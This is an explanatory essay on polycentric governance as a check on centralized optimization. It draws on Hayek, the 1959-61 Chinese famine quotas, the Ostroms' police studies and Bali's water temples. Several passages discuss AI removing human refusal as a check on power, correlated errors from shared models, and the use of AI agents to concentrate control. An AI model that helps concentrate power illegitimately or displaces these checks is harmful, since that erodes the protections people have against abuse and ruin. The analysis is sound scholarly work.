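# Polycentric power as a safeguard against centralized optimization by advanced AI

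## What polycentric power is and what it is meant to protect

Power is polycentric when many formally independent decision centres take account of each other and work under some shared rules. A centre is any body that can make binding decisions in some domain, such as a village council, a ministry, a company or an AI system acting for one of them. In a monocentric arrangement, one body has the last word. Supporters of polycentric power hold that it manages shared resources better than a single manager does and protects people from ruin and abuse. Either claim may weaken once AI lets one centre watch, decide and act on behalf of everybody.

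*Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012) traces the idea to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who argued in 1951 that science succeeds because nobody runs it. Researchers pick their own problems and adjust to one another's results, and the shared ideal of truth keeps their work coherent. Ten years later, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied the term to American metropolitan areas. Reformers saw only chaos in these areas' overlapping towns, counties and special districts and wanted to merge them. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist and Vincent's wife, applied the idea to canals, forests and fisheries. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she disputed the presumption that governments always look after such resources better than their users do.

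### One river, many managers

In an imaginary river basin, hill villages hold the forest at the top. Below them, the river feeds three canals, and the farmers on each canal elect an association that opens the gates, fines water thieves and pays for clearing silt. A town farther down pumps drinking water, and fishers live at the river's mouth. A basin council with delegates from all these groups sets each canal's share of water in a drought, and a court hears disputes the council cannot settle.

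The river's water is a common-pool resource, which means that it is hard to keep people from taking it and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. A farmer who cuts a channel into the canal bank at night keeps the whole extra crop, while the shortage falls mostly on other people. When one centre's decision harms or benefits people outside it, economists call the effect a spillover. An example of a beneficial spillover is that if the hill villages keep their forest, less silt washes into all three canals.

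Nested governance means that local bodies run their own affairs inside larger bodies, which settle disputes and handle what crosses local borders. *Governing Complexity* (2017) gives a typical example: water users' organizations within irrigation systems, which are themselves within river basins. In the invented basin, the neighbours along one ditch decide who cleans it, the canal association sets the order in which ditches get water, and the council deals only with what passes between canals. Each body decides independently, but only on a limited range of questions.

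In centralized optimization, by contrast, one decision-maker chooses actions for the whole system to maximize a single stated goal. Suppose a water authority takes over every gate and aims to maximize total grain. If g1(x1) is the amount of grain grown along the first canal with x1 cubic metres of water, and likewise for the other two, the authority picks x1, x2 and x3 to make g1(x1) + g2(x2) + g3(x3) as large as possible while keeping x1 + x2 + x3 within the river's flow. If each extra cubic metre adds less grain than the one before, and every canal gets some water, the best plan is the one where the last cubic metre adds the same amount of grain on each canal.

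One strength of this approach is that the authority counts the losses an association's withdrawals cause further down the canal, which an association thinking only of its own fields would ignore. But the authority has to know all three yield curves, and it ignores anything outside its sum, including the fish at the river mouth and the drinking water of a hamlet that grows no grain. Polanyi, as Aligica and Tarko recount his objection, went further and argued that where nobody can put the goal into usable form, no authority can command progress toward it, and people have to find their way by trial and error. A single authority need not optimize anything, and a lazy one leaves the gates as they are. AI is relevant partly because it could make it practical for an authority to optimize.

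### Neither delegation nor fragmentation

A system with many offices can still have only one centre of power. Suppose the water authority lets the manager of each canal set the opening hours. This is decentralization, and the basin still has one centre, because the authority can take back the tasks it delegates. Allen (2013), in *A Role for Cooperatives in Managing and Governing Common Pool Resources*, makes this distinction by calling a polycentric system "un-centralized". The political scientist Daniel Elazar used a similar term for federal states, which *Noncentralization* (2006) explains as a constitutional arrangement with several centres of power, none of which can legitimately centralize or decentralize the system alone. Its example is the United States, where amending the constitution requires action by national institutions and then approval by three-quarters of the states. For the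 river, the corresponding question is whether the basin council could abolish a canal association without anyone else's consent.

Fragmentation is the opposite failure. Suppose the three associations remained but the council, the court and every agreement about shares were gone. In the next drought, each association would open its gates as early as it could, and the one with the most armed men would get the water. There would be many centres but no shared rules. Aligica and Tarko reserve the word "polycentric" for centres that operate within an accepted set of rules, though this does not require a single enforcer.

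Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, conceded that the 1961 article had seriously neglected the general system of rules. His later definition is a legal one. In a monocentric system, one office holds the ultimate monopoly of legitimate force. In a polycentric system, no office does, and many officials hold limited and fairly autonomous powers to make, enforce and change legal relationships. He also allowed that a mostly monocentric state can contain polycentric parts, or the reverse. Tufts University's page on *Polycentrism* extends the idea to dictatorships, which contain more centres of power than the phrase "the government" suggests.

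Scholars disagree about whether the definition of polycentric governance should include good results. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) lists eight features that scholars have attached to the term, including autonomy, overlapping authority, overarching rules, mutual adjustment and ease of entry and exit. The last is effective coordination across the whole system, which some scholars require and others treat as an empirical question. *From applying panaceas to mastering complexity*, a comparison of river basins, describes polycentric regimes as ones that combine distributed power with effective coordination structures. That is a sensible description of a well-run basin, but a risky definition to use in an argument. If polycentric systems must coordinate effectively by definition, they can hardly perform badly, because anyone can reclassify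 a failure as mere fragmentation. It is better to require shared rules and some means of mutual adjustment, and leave open how well they work.

### Average performance and protection

*From Firms to Computation* (2025), on the governance of AI, credits polycentric arrangements with two advantages. "Adaptive fit" means that many jurisdictions trying different rules will sooner find rules that work locally. "Resistance to capture" means that scattered veto points make the whole system harder to manipulate from the centre. Adaptive fit concerns how well a system performs on average, while resistance to capture concerns what happens when someone tries to misuse it.

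The claim about averages is open to question. Vincent Ostrom thought the efficiency of a polycentric system depended on units of government that match the reach of the goods they provide, on cooperation between units where both gain, and on some way of resolving their conflicts. Baldwin and colleagues list several objections to polycentric systems: coordination takes a lot of resources, citizens cannot tell who is in charge, powerful players can exploit a complicated system, and a few holdouts can block a response that everyone else wants. If the river needs a flood wall by spring and one association refuses to give up its strip of bank, a single authority will very likely do better.

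The protective claim can survive all of that. Elinor Ostrom's calculation about coastal fisheries in *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* also applies to the canals. Suppose that any change of rules has a one in ten chance of failing. If one authority sets the rules for all three canals, the whole basin fails one time in ten. If three associations decide independently, each still fails one time in ten, so the expected loss is the same, but all three fail together only one time in a thousand. (Her article prints one in a hundred, which is the figure for two authorities.) However, the chance that at least one association fails rises to about 27 percent.

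If the associations are less reliable and each fails 15 percent of the time, the average loss is 50 percent higher than under the single authority, but the chance of losing the entire basin, about one in 300, is still about thirty times lower.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how losses add up. If losing three canals is three times as bad as losing one, the single authority is better, since only the average loss matters. But losing all three is usually worse than that, because farmers on two surviving canals can lend seed and grain to the third, and when all three fail nobody in the basin is left to borrow from. The case for divided control as protection depends on this extra harm from losing all the canals together, and on the associations making their mistakes independently.

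Dividing control also limits the damage from abuse. Someone who seizes the single water authority can cut off water to any village on the river, while someone who seizes one association can cut off only the villages on that canal. But there are now three offices to seize, and a small office may attract less scrutiny. Ostrom names "local tyrannies" among the faults of fully decentralized systems, along with unfair exclusion, stagnation and an inability to manage resources larger than the local unit. Her remedy is to nest smaller governments inside larger ones that protect the rights of people in the smaller ones. The larger body must then be strong enough to overrule a local bully but unable to absorb the associations, and that balance is hard to strike.

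The two claims also require different evidence. Ten years of harvest records from many basins could show which arrangement produces more grain. But they would provide little evidence about how each arrangement would fare in a disaster that strikes once in several centuries, or against a seizure of power that nobody has yet attempted.

### Four mechanisms, and why AI bears on each

Polycentric power is supposed to work through four mechanisms: local knowledge, error containment, exit and restraint through cooperation. Local knowledge mainly supports the claim about averages, and the other three mainly support the claim about protection. AI does not affect all four in the same direction. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), future AI decision systems could reinforce hierarchical control or support participation, depending on how people design them.

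Local knowledge is what people on the spot know about a particular place and time, and it is hard to write down or send to a centre. The gatekeeper on the second canal knows that the east bank leaks after a frost, and which farmer will complain about a late turn but accept it. Ostrom adds that long-time users know their neighbours' norms as well as their water. Advanced AI might carry much of this knowledge to a distant office through sensors, satellite images and systems that interpret ordinary speech. Ostrom also lists a lack of scientific knowledge among the weaknesses of local associations, and the same tools might supply that knowledge.

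Error containment limits the harm from a mistaken decision to one part of a system. If the first association adopts a new watering schedule and the rice rots, the other two still have their crops and know to avoid that schedule. Automation threatens this containment through its speed as well as its reach. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a wrong decision at machine speed can repeat a million times before anyone notices.

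A subtler threat is correlated error, in which formally separate centres make the same mistake because they share a model, a data source or an instruction. *Who Can Say No?* observes that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, has no single centre of control. That does not make its users' mistakes independent. In the earlier example, each of the three associations fails one time in ten. If half of that risk comes from a forecasting model they all use, the chance that all three fail together rises from one in a thousand to about one in twenty. Most of the protection is then lost, even though every association keeps its charter and its vote. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with the hardware can run it, frees the associations from depending on a supplier's servers, but if all three run the same model, they still share its errors.

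Exit is the ability of members to leave a centre for another one or to manage alone. A village on the ridge between two canals can switch associations if the first one cheats it, or dig a well. Ostrom thought local tyranny was worst where leaving is hard. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) identify group size as another limit on exit as a check. If one of five villages stops sharing the cost of a dam, each of the others pays a quarter more, but if one of five hundred stops, hardly anyone notices. The accountable size is the largest membership at which the threat of one member leaving still deters a centre from exploiting that member. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ask whether this check still works when people hand their decisions to AI agents, systems that take actions on a person's or organization's behalf rather than only answering questions. An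 agent could make leaving easier by comparing terms every day, but it would make leaving harder if it held years of a village's records in a form no rival could read.

Restraint through cooperation is the limit on rulers that comes from needing many people to carry out their orders. If the head of the basin council wants to cut off water to a village for how it voted, someone must close the gate and others must guard it. Some of those people have relatives in the village and may refuse. This check limits even a monocentric ruler, so its loss would matter greatly in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

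Motorized gates under AI control need no such people. A developer can try to build the refusal into the machine, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it wants to. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values the company intends for its models. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. The comparison is imperfect in one respect, because Anthropic writes this document and trains the model on it, while a general does not write a soldier's conscience. A refusal that the centre has installed and could remove in the next version looks more like delegated authority than an independent check.

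## 1920 to 1982: central planning, the Chinese famine and the police studies

Economists were arguing about whether one centre could run a whole economy decades before anyone described power as polycentric. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not use its resources rationally, however able and honest its planners were. His objection concerned the prices of capital goods, such as the steel, cement and machines used to make other things. Suppose a country's cement could be used either to line a canal or to build a bridge. In a market, the canal builders and the bridge builders would bid against each other, and the price would show roughly what the cement was worth to the losing bidder. If the state owns the cement and both projects, nobody bids. The planners can count the tons each project needs, but they have no common unit for comparing the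 water saved by lining the canal with the shorter road the bridge would allow.

Oskar Lange in 1936 and Abba Lerner in 1938 replied to Mises that a planning board could set the prices itself, as *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) recounts. In Lange's version, the board would announce a price for cement, then lower it if cement piled up in the yards or raise it if builders queued. Managers of state firms would take the announced prices as fixed, choose the cheapest way to produce, and expand until one more ton cost as much to make as it sold for. This was a good answer to Mises because the board needs no private owners. It also need not understand canals or bridges, because shortages and surpluses show it which prices are wrong.

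### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) moved the argument from prices to knowledge. Hayek conceded that if one mind knew everybody's wants, every resource and every technique, the best plan would follow by logic. Its rule would be the one from the invented river basin, where the last cubic metre of water is worth the same on every canal. He objected that no single mind ever has all these facts. Everyone in the dispute wanted some kind of planning, he wrote, but they disagreed about whether one authority or many separate people should do it. Joseph Schumpeter, another Austrian economist, had written that consumers automatically value the means of production when they value the goods those means produce. Hayek answered that this follows only for a mind that also knows the supply conditions of every input, and no consumer knows them.

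He argues that knowledge is dispersed, that much of it is tacit, and that it goes out of date. These claims are easy to confuse, but a defender of planning needs a different answer to each.

Hayek's examples of dispersed knowledge are ordinary. One person knows of an idle machine, another knows of surplus stock that could fill a gap in supply, and a shipper makes a living from the half-empty voyages of tramp steamers. Hayek granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but facts like these are not scientific knowledge. Taken alone, dispersal is his weakest claim, because a centre can collect scattered facts, as it does in a census.

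Hayek argued that knowledge of time and place cannot enter statistics, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location and quality. A return showing 10,000 tons of cement does not show that 500 tons of it got wet. Economists now call such knowledge tacit, but that word does not appear in Hayek's essay, and he was making a weaker claim than that people cannot put what they know into words. The shipper could have told a planner about the half-empty steamer, had the planner known to ask. Much of Hayek's local knowledge was only unrecorded, which leaves room for Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument that AI turns more and more of it into data a centre can hold.

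The claim about time is harder to answer. Hayek held that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". If nothing changed, planners could work out the answer once and keep to it. But suppliers fail to deliver and others step in, acting on news that nobody had the day before, and national totals look steady only because people keep making such corrections. A centre that receives perfect figures three months late will get these decisions wrong, even if everything it needs to know can be expressed in numbers. Lange's board faces the same difficulty. Hayek had objected in 1940 that such a board could revise its prices only at intervals and for broad classes of goods, whereas traders revise theirs all day and item by item.

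Leaving decisions to the person on the spot creates a problem, because that person cannot see the rest of the economy. Hayek's solution was the price system. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers use less tin without knowing why. Demand then moves to substitutes for tin, and then to substitutes for those.

Prices reflect only the wants of people who can pay, and much of what neighbours share has no price. Hayek's argument for local decisions applies to the farmers on a canal, because they know their own fields better than any ministry does. But no market shows them how their withdrawals harm the town downstream, so they need councils, courts or agreements to bring that harm to their attention.

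### The grain quotas of 1959

The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, more than any other famine in history. The central government controlled the production, storage and distribution of food. It had banned private trade and private stores of grain, and peasants ate in communal kitchens and could not move elsewhere. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) reports that grain output per head fell by about 15 percent in 1959 and that the state took a larger share than the year before. Official figures still imply that the countryside kept about 2,329 calories per person per day. The paper estimates that people needed 804 calories a day to avoid death, averaged over adults, children and the old, and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy growth. On these figures the average villager had enough, so some villages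 must have had far less than the average.

During the famine, provinces that grew more grain per head had higher death rates, although the two had no clear link in ordinary years. An increase of one standard deviation in grain output per head was associated with a rise of about half a standard deviation in mortality.

Officials had inflated harvest reports in those years, which could have produced a false pattern. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated each province's harvest from temperature, rainfall, soil, land area and rural population, with a formula fitted to other years. They also ran a check that used no figures reported by local officials during the famine, counting the survivors born in each year in 511 counties from the 1990 census. In counties with good growing conditions, the groups born around the famine were unusually small.

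They explain this by the way the state collected grain. The government fixed each region's quota in advance, based on harvests that were usually two or more years old, and took a larger share from productive regions. It did not lower the quota when the harvest was poor. They illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain to keep its people alive. Harvests are normal four years in five, and a bad harvest is 20 percent smaller everywhere. The government sets quotas that would give all three places the same amount of grain on average.

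| | Normal harvest (tons) | Fixed quota | Left in a normal year | Bad harvest | Left in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive region | 250 | 106 | 144 | 200 | 94 |
| Poorer region | 170 | 29 | 141 | 136 | 107 |
| City | 0 | receives 134 | 134 | 0 | 134 |

In the bad year, only the region with the best land starves. Yet the two regions together grow 336 tons, so each of the three places would get 112 tons if the government divided the grain after counting it.

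To see how much this mechanism mattered in China, they estimated how much the government would have expected each province to grow in 1954 to 1964 and compared that with how much the province probably grew. Deaths rose where the harvest fell short of expectations. With no shortfall, their model predicts a death rate of about 10.3 per thousand, close to the 10.7 of the three years before the famine. They attribute between 32 and 43 percent of famine deaths to the quota rule, depending on which other factors they control for, but call the calculation crude.

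Economists often read the famine as support for Hayek. It does support his point about time, but it supports his point about tacit knowledge much less, because any clerk can write down the size of a harvest. The figures arrived late because verifying a harvest often took more than twelve months and the purges of 1957 had removed many of the statisticians. A committee of about seven men made nearly all the decisions about grain, and Mao Zedong cut its meetings from two a week to six a year.

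Beijing also could not always trust local reports, a problem that Hayek's essay hardly considers. Local leaders sometimes hid grain, to keep it or to lower Beijing's expectations, and sometimes exaggerated the harvest to win favour. A quota that ignored the current year's report removed much of the reward for lying in it. The rigidity that killed people in 1959 was thus partly a reasonable defence against false reports, and to loosen the quotas Beijing would have needed another way to learn the true size of the harvest.

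### Rival explanations of the famine

Other causes must account for well over half of the deaths. The government blamed the weather and local officials who reported harvests that did not exist. The charge against officials has some merit, because provincial leaders competed for promotion by showing zeal. James Kung and Shuo Chen estimated in 2011 that political radicalism, which raised the amount of grain provinces handed over, explains about 16 percent of famine deaths. Meng and colleagues treat exaggeration as complementary to their own explanation. They argue that inflated reports raised the targets, but that a flexible government would have corrected the error once the real harvest was in. This assumes the government could have found out the size of the real harvest, which is hard when the people counting it are the ones exaggerating. The two explanations are probably harder to separate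 than the percentages suggest.

Other economists point to the government's preference for feeding the cities, its export commitments, and waste in the communal kitchens. Meng and colleagues tested the first explanation and found a link in the expected direction, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance. They also found that fanaticism could not explain where the deaths occurred, since the more productive provinces had, if anything, pursued the period's radical policies with less zeal.

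The economist Amartya Sen emphasizes the lack of a free press in explaining the famine. He argues that functioning democracies with free newspapers do not have famines, because reporters publicize hunger early and governments fear the voters. He also argues that censorship misled China's rulers, who read favorable reports from officials competing for credit and had no critical newspapers to contradict them. The government did restrict news of the famine. Comparing provinces cannot show how many lives a free press would have saved, because no province had one.

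Ignorance is also only a partial explanation for the famine. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, raised the danger of famine at a meeting of the leadership. Other leaders doubted that output had fallen, or blamed villages for weak enforcement of the collective system. They went ahead with that autumn's grain collection despite the warning. This looks more like a failure of restraint than of information, since nobody outside the small group at the top could make it change the policy.

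The famine is imperfect evidence for polycentric power, because Meng and colleagues compared a rigid central government with a flexible one, and in their model the flexible one prevents the famine. Dispersed decisions can also fail. Sen found that in the Bengal famine of 1943, many rural labourers starved partly because they could not afford food from districts that had a surplus. The Chinese state also helped to end the famine it had helped to cause. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, drew down 30 million tons of reserves and began to import more grain than it exported, which no single village could have done. By then officials had also kept people alive until the next harvest by letting households store their own food again and grow strips of sweet potato, and by sometimes ignoring illegal trade between regions.

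### The arithmetic of independent errors

However many of the famine deaths the quota rule caused, it was deadly because it applied one committee's mistake to every province at once. Error containment is the hope that separate centres would have made separate mistakes. The arithmetic extends the earlier example of the three canal associations.

Suppose any centre has a 10 percent chance of choosing a disastrous policy. If one centre decides for the whole country, the whole country fails 10 percent of the time. If ten centres each govern a tenth of the country and err independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. The chance that none fails is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35 percent, so at least one fails about 65 percent of the time. Some part of the country is therefore in trouble far more often than under a single centre, but the trouble is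 usually small. Exactly one centre fails 39 percent of the time, exactly two fail 19 percent of the time, and five or more fail about once in 600 trials.

As with the three canals, the expected loss is the same under both arrangements, and the benefit of having ten centres is avoiding total loss. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the share that fails, so that losing everything is a hundred times as bad as losing a tenth. If total failure counts as 1, the single centre's expected harm is 0.1 and that of the ten centres is 0.019, less than a fifth as much. Under that assumption, the ten centres could each be wrong 28 percent of the time, nearly three times as often as the single centre, before they did more harm than it on average.

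The difference grows over time. If the country faces such a choice once a decade, a single centre has a 65 percent chance of ruining the whole country at least once in a century. With ten centres, the chance of the whole country being ruined in that time is about one in a billion.

The result depends on damage staying where it starts. When one failure harms everyone, dividing control can increase the risk. For example, if ten boards each maintain one stretch of the dyke around the same low-lying land, neglect by any board floods everyone. If each board fails independently 10 percent of the time, the land floods 65 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent under a single authority with the same failure rate.

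It also depends on the centres being independent, and it is easy to overestimate how independent they are. China had provincial governments in 1959, but they all collected grain under the same rule, so for this purpose they were one centre. Separate centres can also fail together because one drought covers them all or because they rely on the same adviser, as many AI agents do when they run on the same model. Independent regions may still need each other's food. In the table of grain quotas, the city grows nothing and would starve every year without deliveries from the farming regions. The best arrangement for such a country lets each region make its own decisions, even mistaken ones, but requires the regions to share food afterwards.

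### The case against one metropolitan government

The same dispute arose over American suburbs, where the stakes were lower and researchers could measure results. In their 1961 article, Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren criticized reformers who wanted one government for each metropolitan area, which they nicknamed "Gargantua". They agreed that some problems need a large unit, such as running a harbour or cleaning a region's air. But they argued that a government of that size would handle a neighbourhood's needs clumsily, because requests would have to pass through a long hierarchy and compete with everyone else's. They also separated deciding on a service from producing it. The small city of Lakewood, California, bought its policing from Los Angeles County, so it could benefit from the county's scale and still switch to another provider. The article was theoretical and left open whether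 small governments in fact served people well.

Policing became the test case for centralization. National commissions in 1967 and 1973 and other bodies proposed cutting the number of police agencies in metropolitan areas by as much as 90 percent, or setting a minimum size of between 10 and 50 officers per agency. In *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (1976), Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker noted that none of the major proposals cited empirical evidence.

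Elinor Ostrom (1974), in *Community, Public Services and Responsiveness*, writes that the reformers believed policing, like water supply, would get cheaper per person as the provider grew. They also wanted to end the corruption of neighbourhood politics, and some later hoped that a metropolitan force would make rich suburbs pay for services in poor districts.

In *Police Consolidation and Economies-of-Scale* (1976), Elinor Ostrom disputed the claim that merging police departments would lower costs. Large producers have lower unit costs when they can spread a big fixed cost over many units. A crime laboratory can do this because its equipment is expensive and each extra test costs little. Patrol cannot, because police departments spend 80 to 90 percent of their budgets on staff, and more patrols require more officers and then more supervisors. Police also depend on residents to report crimes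 and describe suspects, and Ostrom expected residents of a large jurisdiction to help less readily.

Her survey of research on large forces supports this, and it resembles Hayek's argument applied to a public service. Reformed departments had replaced foot patrols with radio cars and kept moving officers between districts, partly to prevent corruption, so fewer officers came to know any one place. In cities that had suffered major riots, about a third of police in mostly black neighbourhoods did not know any important youth leader well enough to speak to, although 89 percent knew at least six shopkeepers and clerks that well. In New York, 80 percent of experienced patrolmen agreed that nobody could always follow the department's 400-page rulebook and still work efficiently. Most of those with two years' service still thought that a patrolman should never depart from it, for his own good.

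### Matched neighbourhoods in Indianapolis and Chicago

To compare departments fairly, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues looked for similar places with different police forces. Around Indianapolis they chose three small independent communities, Beech Grove, Lawrence and Speedway, and matched them with adjoining neighbourhoods that the city force patrolled. Interviewers asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, how fast the police came, what the officers did, and how they rated the service. In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker summarize this study and similar ones in white, middle-class areas. Forces serving fewer than 20,000 people provided more service than forces serving 200,000 to 450,000, at similar or lower cost. In a further comparison of 102 departments serving from 10,000 to 8 million people, the smaller ones did as well or better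 for similar or lower spending.

To test whether small forces do well only because comfortable suburbs are easy to police, Ostrom and Whitaker compared Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, two poor black villages outside Chicago, with three similar neighbourhoods inside the city. The villages had four and six full-time officers, plus part-timers paid $1.60 an hour, and their patrol cars were often out of service because repairs cost too much. Chicago's department had 12,500 officers and was one of the best trained in the country. Each village spent about $40,000 a year on its police, and the city spent more than fourteen times that on each of the three neighbourhoods.

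They interviewed a little over 200 people in the villages and nearly 300 in the city. Some of the results follow, as percentages of those who answered each question.

| Residents who | Villages | Chicago neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| had not been a victim of crime in the past year | 75 | 74 |
| did not stay at home for fear of crime | 58 | 45 |
| said police arrived in under five minutes | 60 | 48 |
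| received effective help from the police | 95 | 94 |
| believed local police do not take bribes | 37 | 21 |
| believed police treat everyone equally | 46 | 18 |
| believed police look out for the average citizen | 56 | 36 |

Of fifteen such measures, the villages did better on seven and about the same as the city on eight. The gaps were widest in residents' opinions of their police and narrowest in crime. Villagers were no safer than people in the city, but they were much more likely to think the police fair. That perception still mattered a great deal because policing had become a cause of riots, and the villages achieved it with very little money.

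The evidence is weak in places. Only 30 villagers and 44 city residents answered the question about arrival times. The matching was imperfect, since 37 percent of the village respondents lived in public housing and none of the city respondents did, although Ostrom and Whitaker expected this to lower the villages' ratings. The fourteenfold difference also compares spending by whole areas, not spending per person. Chicago's police budget came to about $57 for each of its 3.4 million residents, five to ten times the $6 to $11 per person that the villages spent, depending on the population count used. The village figures leave out the detective and laboratory work that the Cook County sheriff supplied, which accounts for part of the villages' lower spending.

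### How 1,400 police agencies divided the work

Such borrowing was normal. Ostrom and colleagues surveyed 80 metropolitan areas in 31 states and found more than 1,400 agencies that patrolled, controlled traffic or investigated crimes. Half of the patrol agencies had ten sworn officers or fewer. Only 15 percent of agencies trained their own recruits and 8 percent ran their own laboratory tests, because state agencies, sheriffs and regional academies did this work for the rest.

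The many police agencies had mostly divided the work among themselves, although critics had expected duplication. A village force might patrol from eight in the morning until midnight and leave the rest of the night to the sheriff, while state police patrolled the freeways. About nine in ten agencies gave or received emergency help across their borders, often without a formal agreement. Thirty states let officers chase a suspect anywhere in the state in at least some circumstances.

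Small departments also put a larger share of their officers on the street. At ten in the evening, a typical department with 5 to 20 officers had between a fifth and a quarter of them out on duty, while a typical department with more than 150 had about an eighth. Some of the large departments' remaining officers were detectives and specialists, but these departments also had a smaller share of their patrol officers on the street at that hour.

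This survey measured how agencies organized themselves, not whether people were safer. It also excluded metropolitan areas that had more than 1.5 million people or crossed state lines, where coordination is probably hardest. The results are strong evidence against the assumption that having many agencies must lead to chaos, but they apply less to New York or Chicago. Merging the smallest departments would have changed little for most people, because a fifth of the agencies employed four fifths of the officers.

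### Spillovers and unequal tax bases

The police studies surveyed residents about their own streets, so the surveys could not show whether burglars had moved from a well-patrolled village to the next town. This is a weakness because a force can please its own voters by pushing trouble onto its neighbours. One of the two Chicago villages was a well-known speed trap, and until shortly before the study, fines from passing drivers had paid for most of its police. The villages also lost from spillovers, because richer towns nearby often hired away officers the villages had paid to train.

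Elinor Ostrom answered that each task should go to a body large enough to contain its effects. State and federal agencies should pursue organized crime, which is too widespread for even a metropolitan force, and shared squads of detectives can handle murders. A payroll tax can make commuters contribute to the city that protects them during the day. She added that a second agency is useful against corruption, because an outside force can investigate a department whose superiors are taking bribes. These proposals are sensible, but they imply that small forces work well only inside a larger structure, and the studies do not show how often such structures are built.

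Unequal tax bases are a harder problem. A poor village that governs itself has little to tax, and critics of community control called such self-government a cruel joke. Ostrom and Whitaker replied that big cities had not clearly redistributed much to their poor either, and that a state or county can send money to a village without taking over its police. Illinois had begun to return a small share of its income tax to local governments, and both mayors said the money was important to them.

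The villages were too small and too poor to qualify for most state and federal grants, and the only federal police grant open to them in 1970 was for studying how to merge with their neighbours. When seven local communities later applied together for a crime prevention grant, they lost it because none of them could raise the matching funds.

Money from higher levels of government can change whom the police answer to. Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2016) reviewed later attempts to spread community policing across the United States and concluded that they were generally ineffective and often unsustainable. They blame the dealings between federal, state and local agencies for leading police to put federal priorities ahead of their communities' priorities. A village that accepts outside money because its tax base is weak may keep its own police chief but lose much of its say over what the police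 do.

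## 1971 to 2002: rice terraces, canals and the rules of lasting commons

A town can keep most of the benefits of its police within its borders, but this is much harder with a river or a pasture. In his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share such resources will ruin them. He described a pasture open to everyone, where a herder who adds a cow keeps all the income from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with all the other herders. Suppose there are ten herders, and each extra cow earns its owner 1 but costs the group 2 in lost grass. The owner bears only 0.2 of that cost, so he gains 0.8. But if all ten add a cow, each earns 1 and loses 2, which leaves everyone 1 worse off.

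According to *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016), Hardin concluded that either the state must control a shared resource or private owners must divide it up. Private ownership is awkward for a river because the water does not stay on one owner's land, so for irrigation his argument pointed mostly to the state. The herders in his example have no rules and never talk to one another, yet many scholars presumed until the 1980s that real users could not organize themselves either.

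### Planting dates and water temples in Bali

Rice farmers on the Indonesian island of Bali had been sharing streams for about nine centuries when Hardin wrote. Farmers who draw on the same water source form an association called a subak, usually with 50 to 400 members. They choose their irrigation schedule by consensus.

Choosing when to plant is difficult because the schedule that spreads out demand for water also helps pests survive. A paddy needs the most water at the start of a crop, when the farmer has to soak dry ground, so if everyone on a stream plants at once, the lowest fields may run short. If everyone plants at different times, the water goes further, but rats, insects and plant diseases can always move to another growing crop. When neighbours harvest together and leave a large area fallow, the pests lose their food. Lansing and Miller (2004), in *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological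 Feedback*, cite field data that put pest losses at around 1 percent after synchronized harvests and 50 percent or more under continual cropping.

The subaks coordinate their dates through a hierarchy of water temples. On the upper Petanu river, for example, one weir feeds 350 hectares belonging to ten subaks. The terraces form two blocks, each with its own temple. Both congregations also belong to a larger temple, where delegates from the ten subaks meet once a year to decide the cropping pattern. The main temple stands beside the crater lake that Balinese farmers regard as the source of their water. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* (Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside, 2017) reports that the main temple's priests advise on when to start planting, settle disputes and approve new canals and tunnels. A subak can fine members who steal water or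 miss work, cut off their water or expel them, and a regional network can cut off water to a whole subak.

In the 1970s the Indonesian government wanted to export rice. On the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, the authorities in Bali legally required farmers to grow new high-yielding varieties and to plant two or three crops a year. Officials called farmers who refused backward and unpatriotic. The subaks lost the right to set their own schedules, which left the temples with nothing to coordinate. By 1977 the new rice covered 70 percent of the terraces in southern Bali.

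Harvests rose at first. Within two years, local agricultural workers were reporting "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations", according to *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017). The authorities tried to control the pests with new rice varieties. One, IR-36, resisted the brown planthopper, an insect, but soon succumbed to the tungro virus. Its replacement resisted tungro but succumbed to a fungus. Output dropped sharply between 1982 and 1985, and some areas lost nearly their whole crop. Farmers remember the period as *poso*, a time of hunger and failed harvests.

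In 1985 the public works department in Tabanan, the island's largest rice-growing district, blamed the pest outbreaks on farmers planting all year where water was plentiful and without a common schedule where it was scarce. The Bank's final evaluation team later acknowledged that harvests began to recover only when farmers went back to synchronized planting of their own accord. Official reports had previously mentioned the temples only as a "rice cult", but the government now supports their role in pest control.

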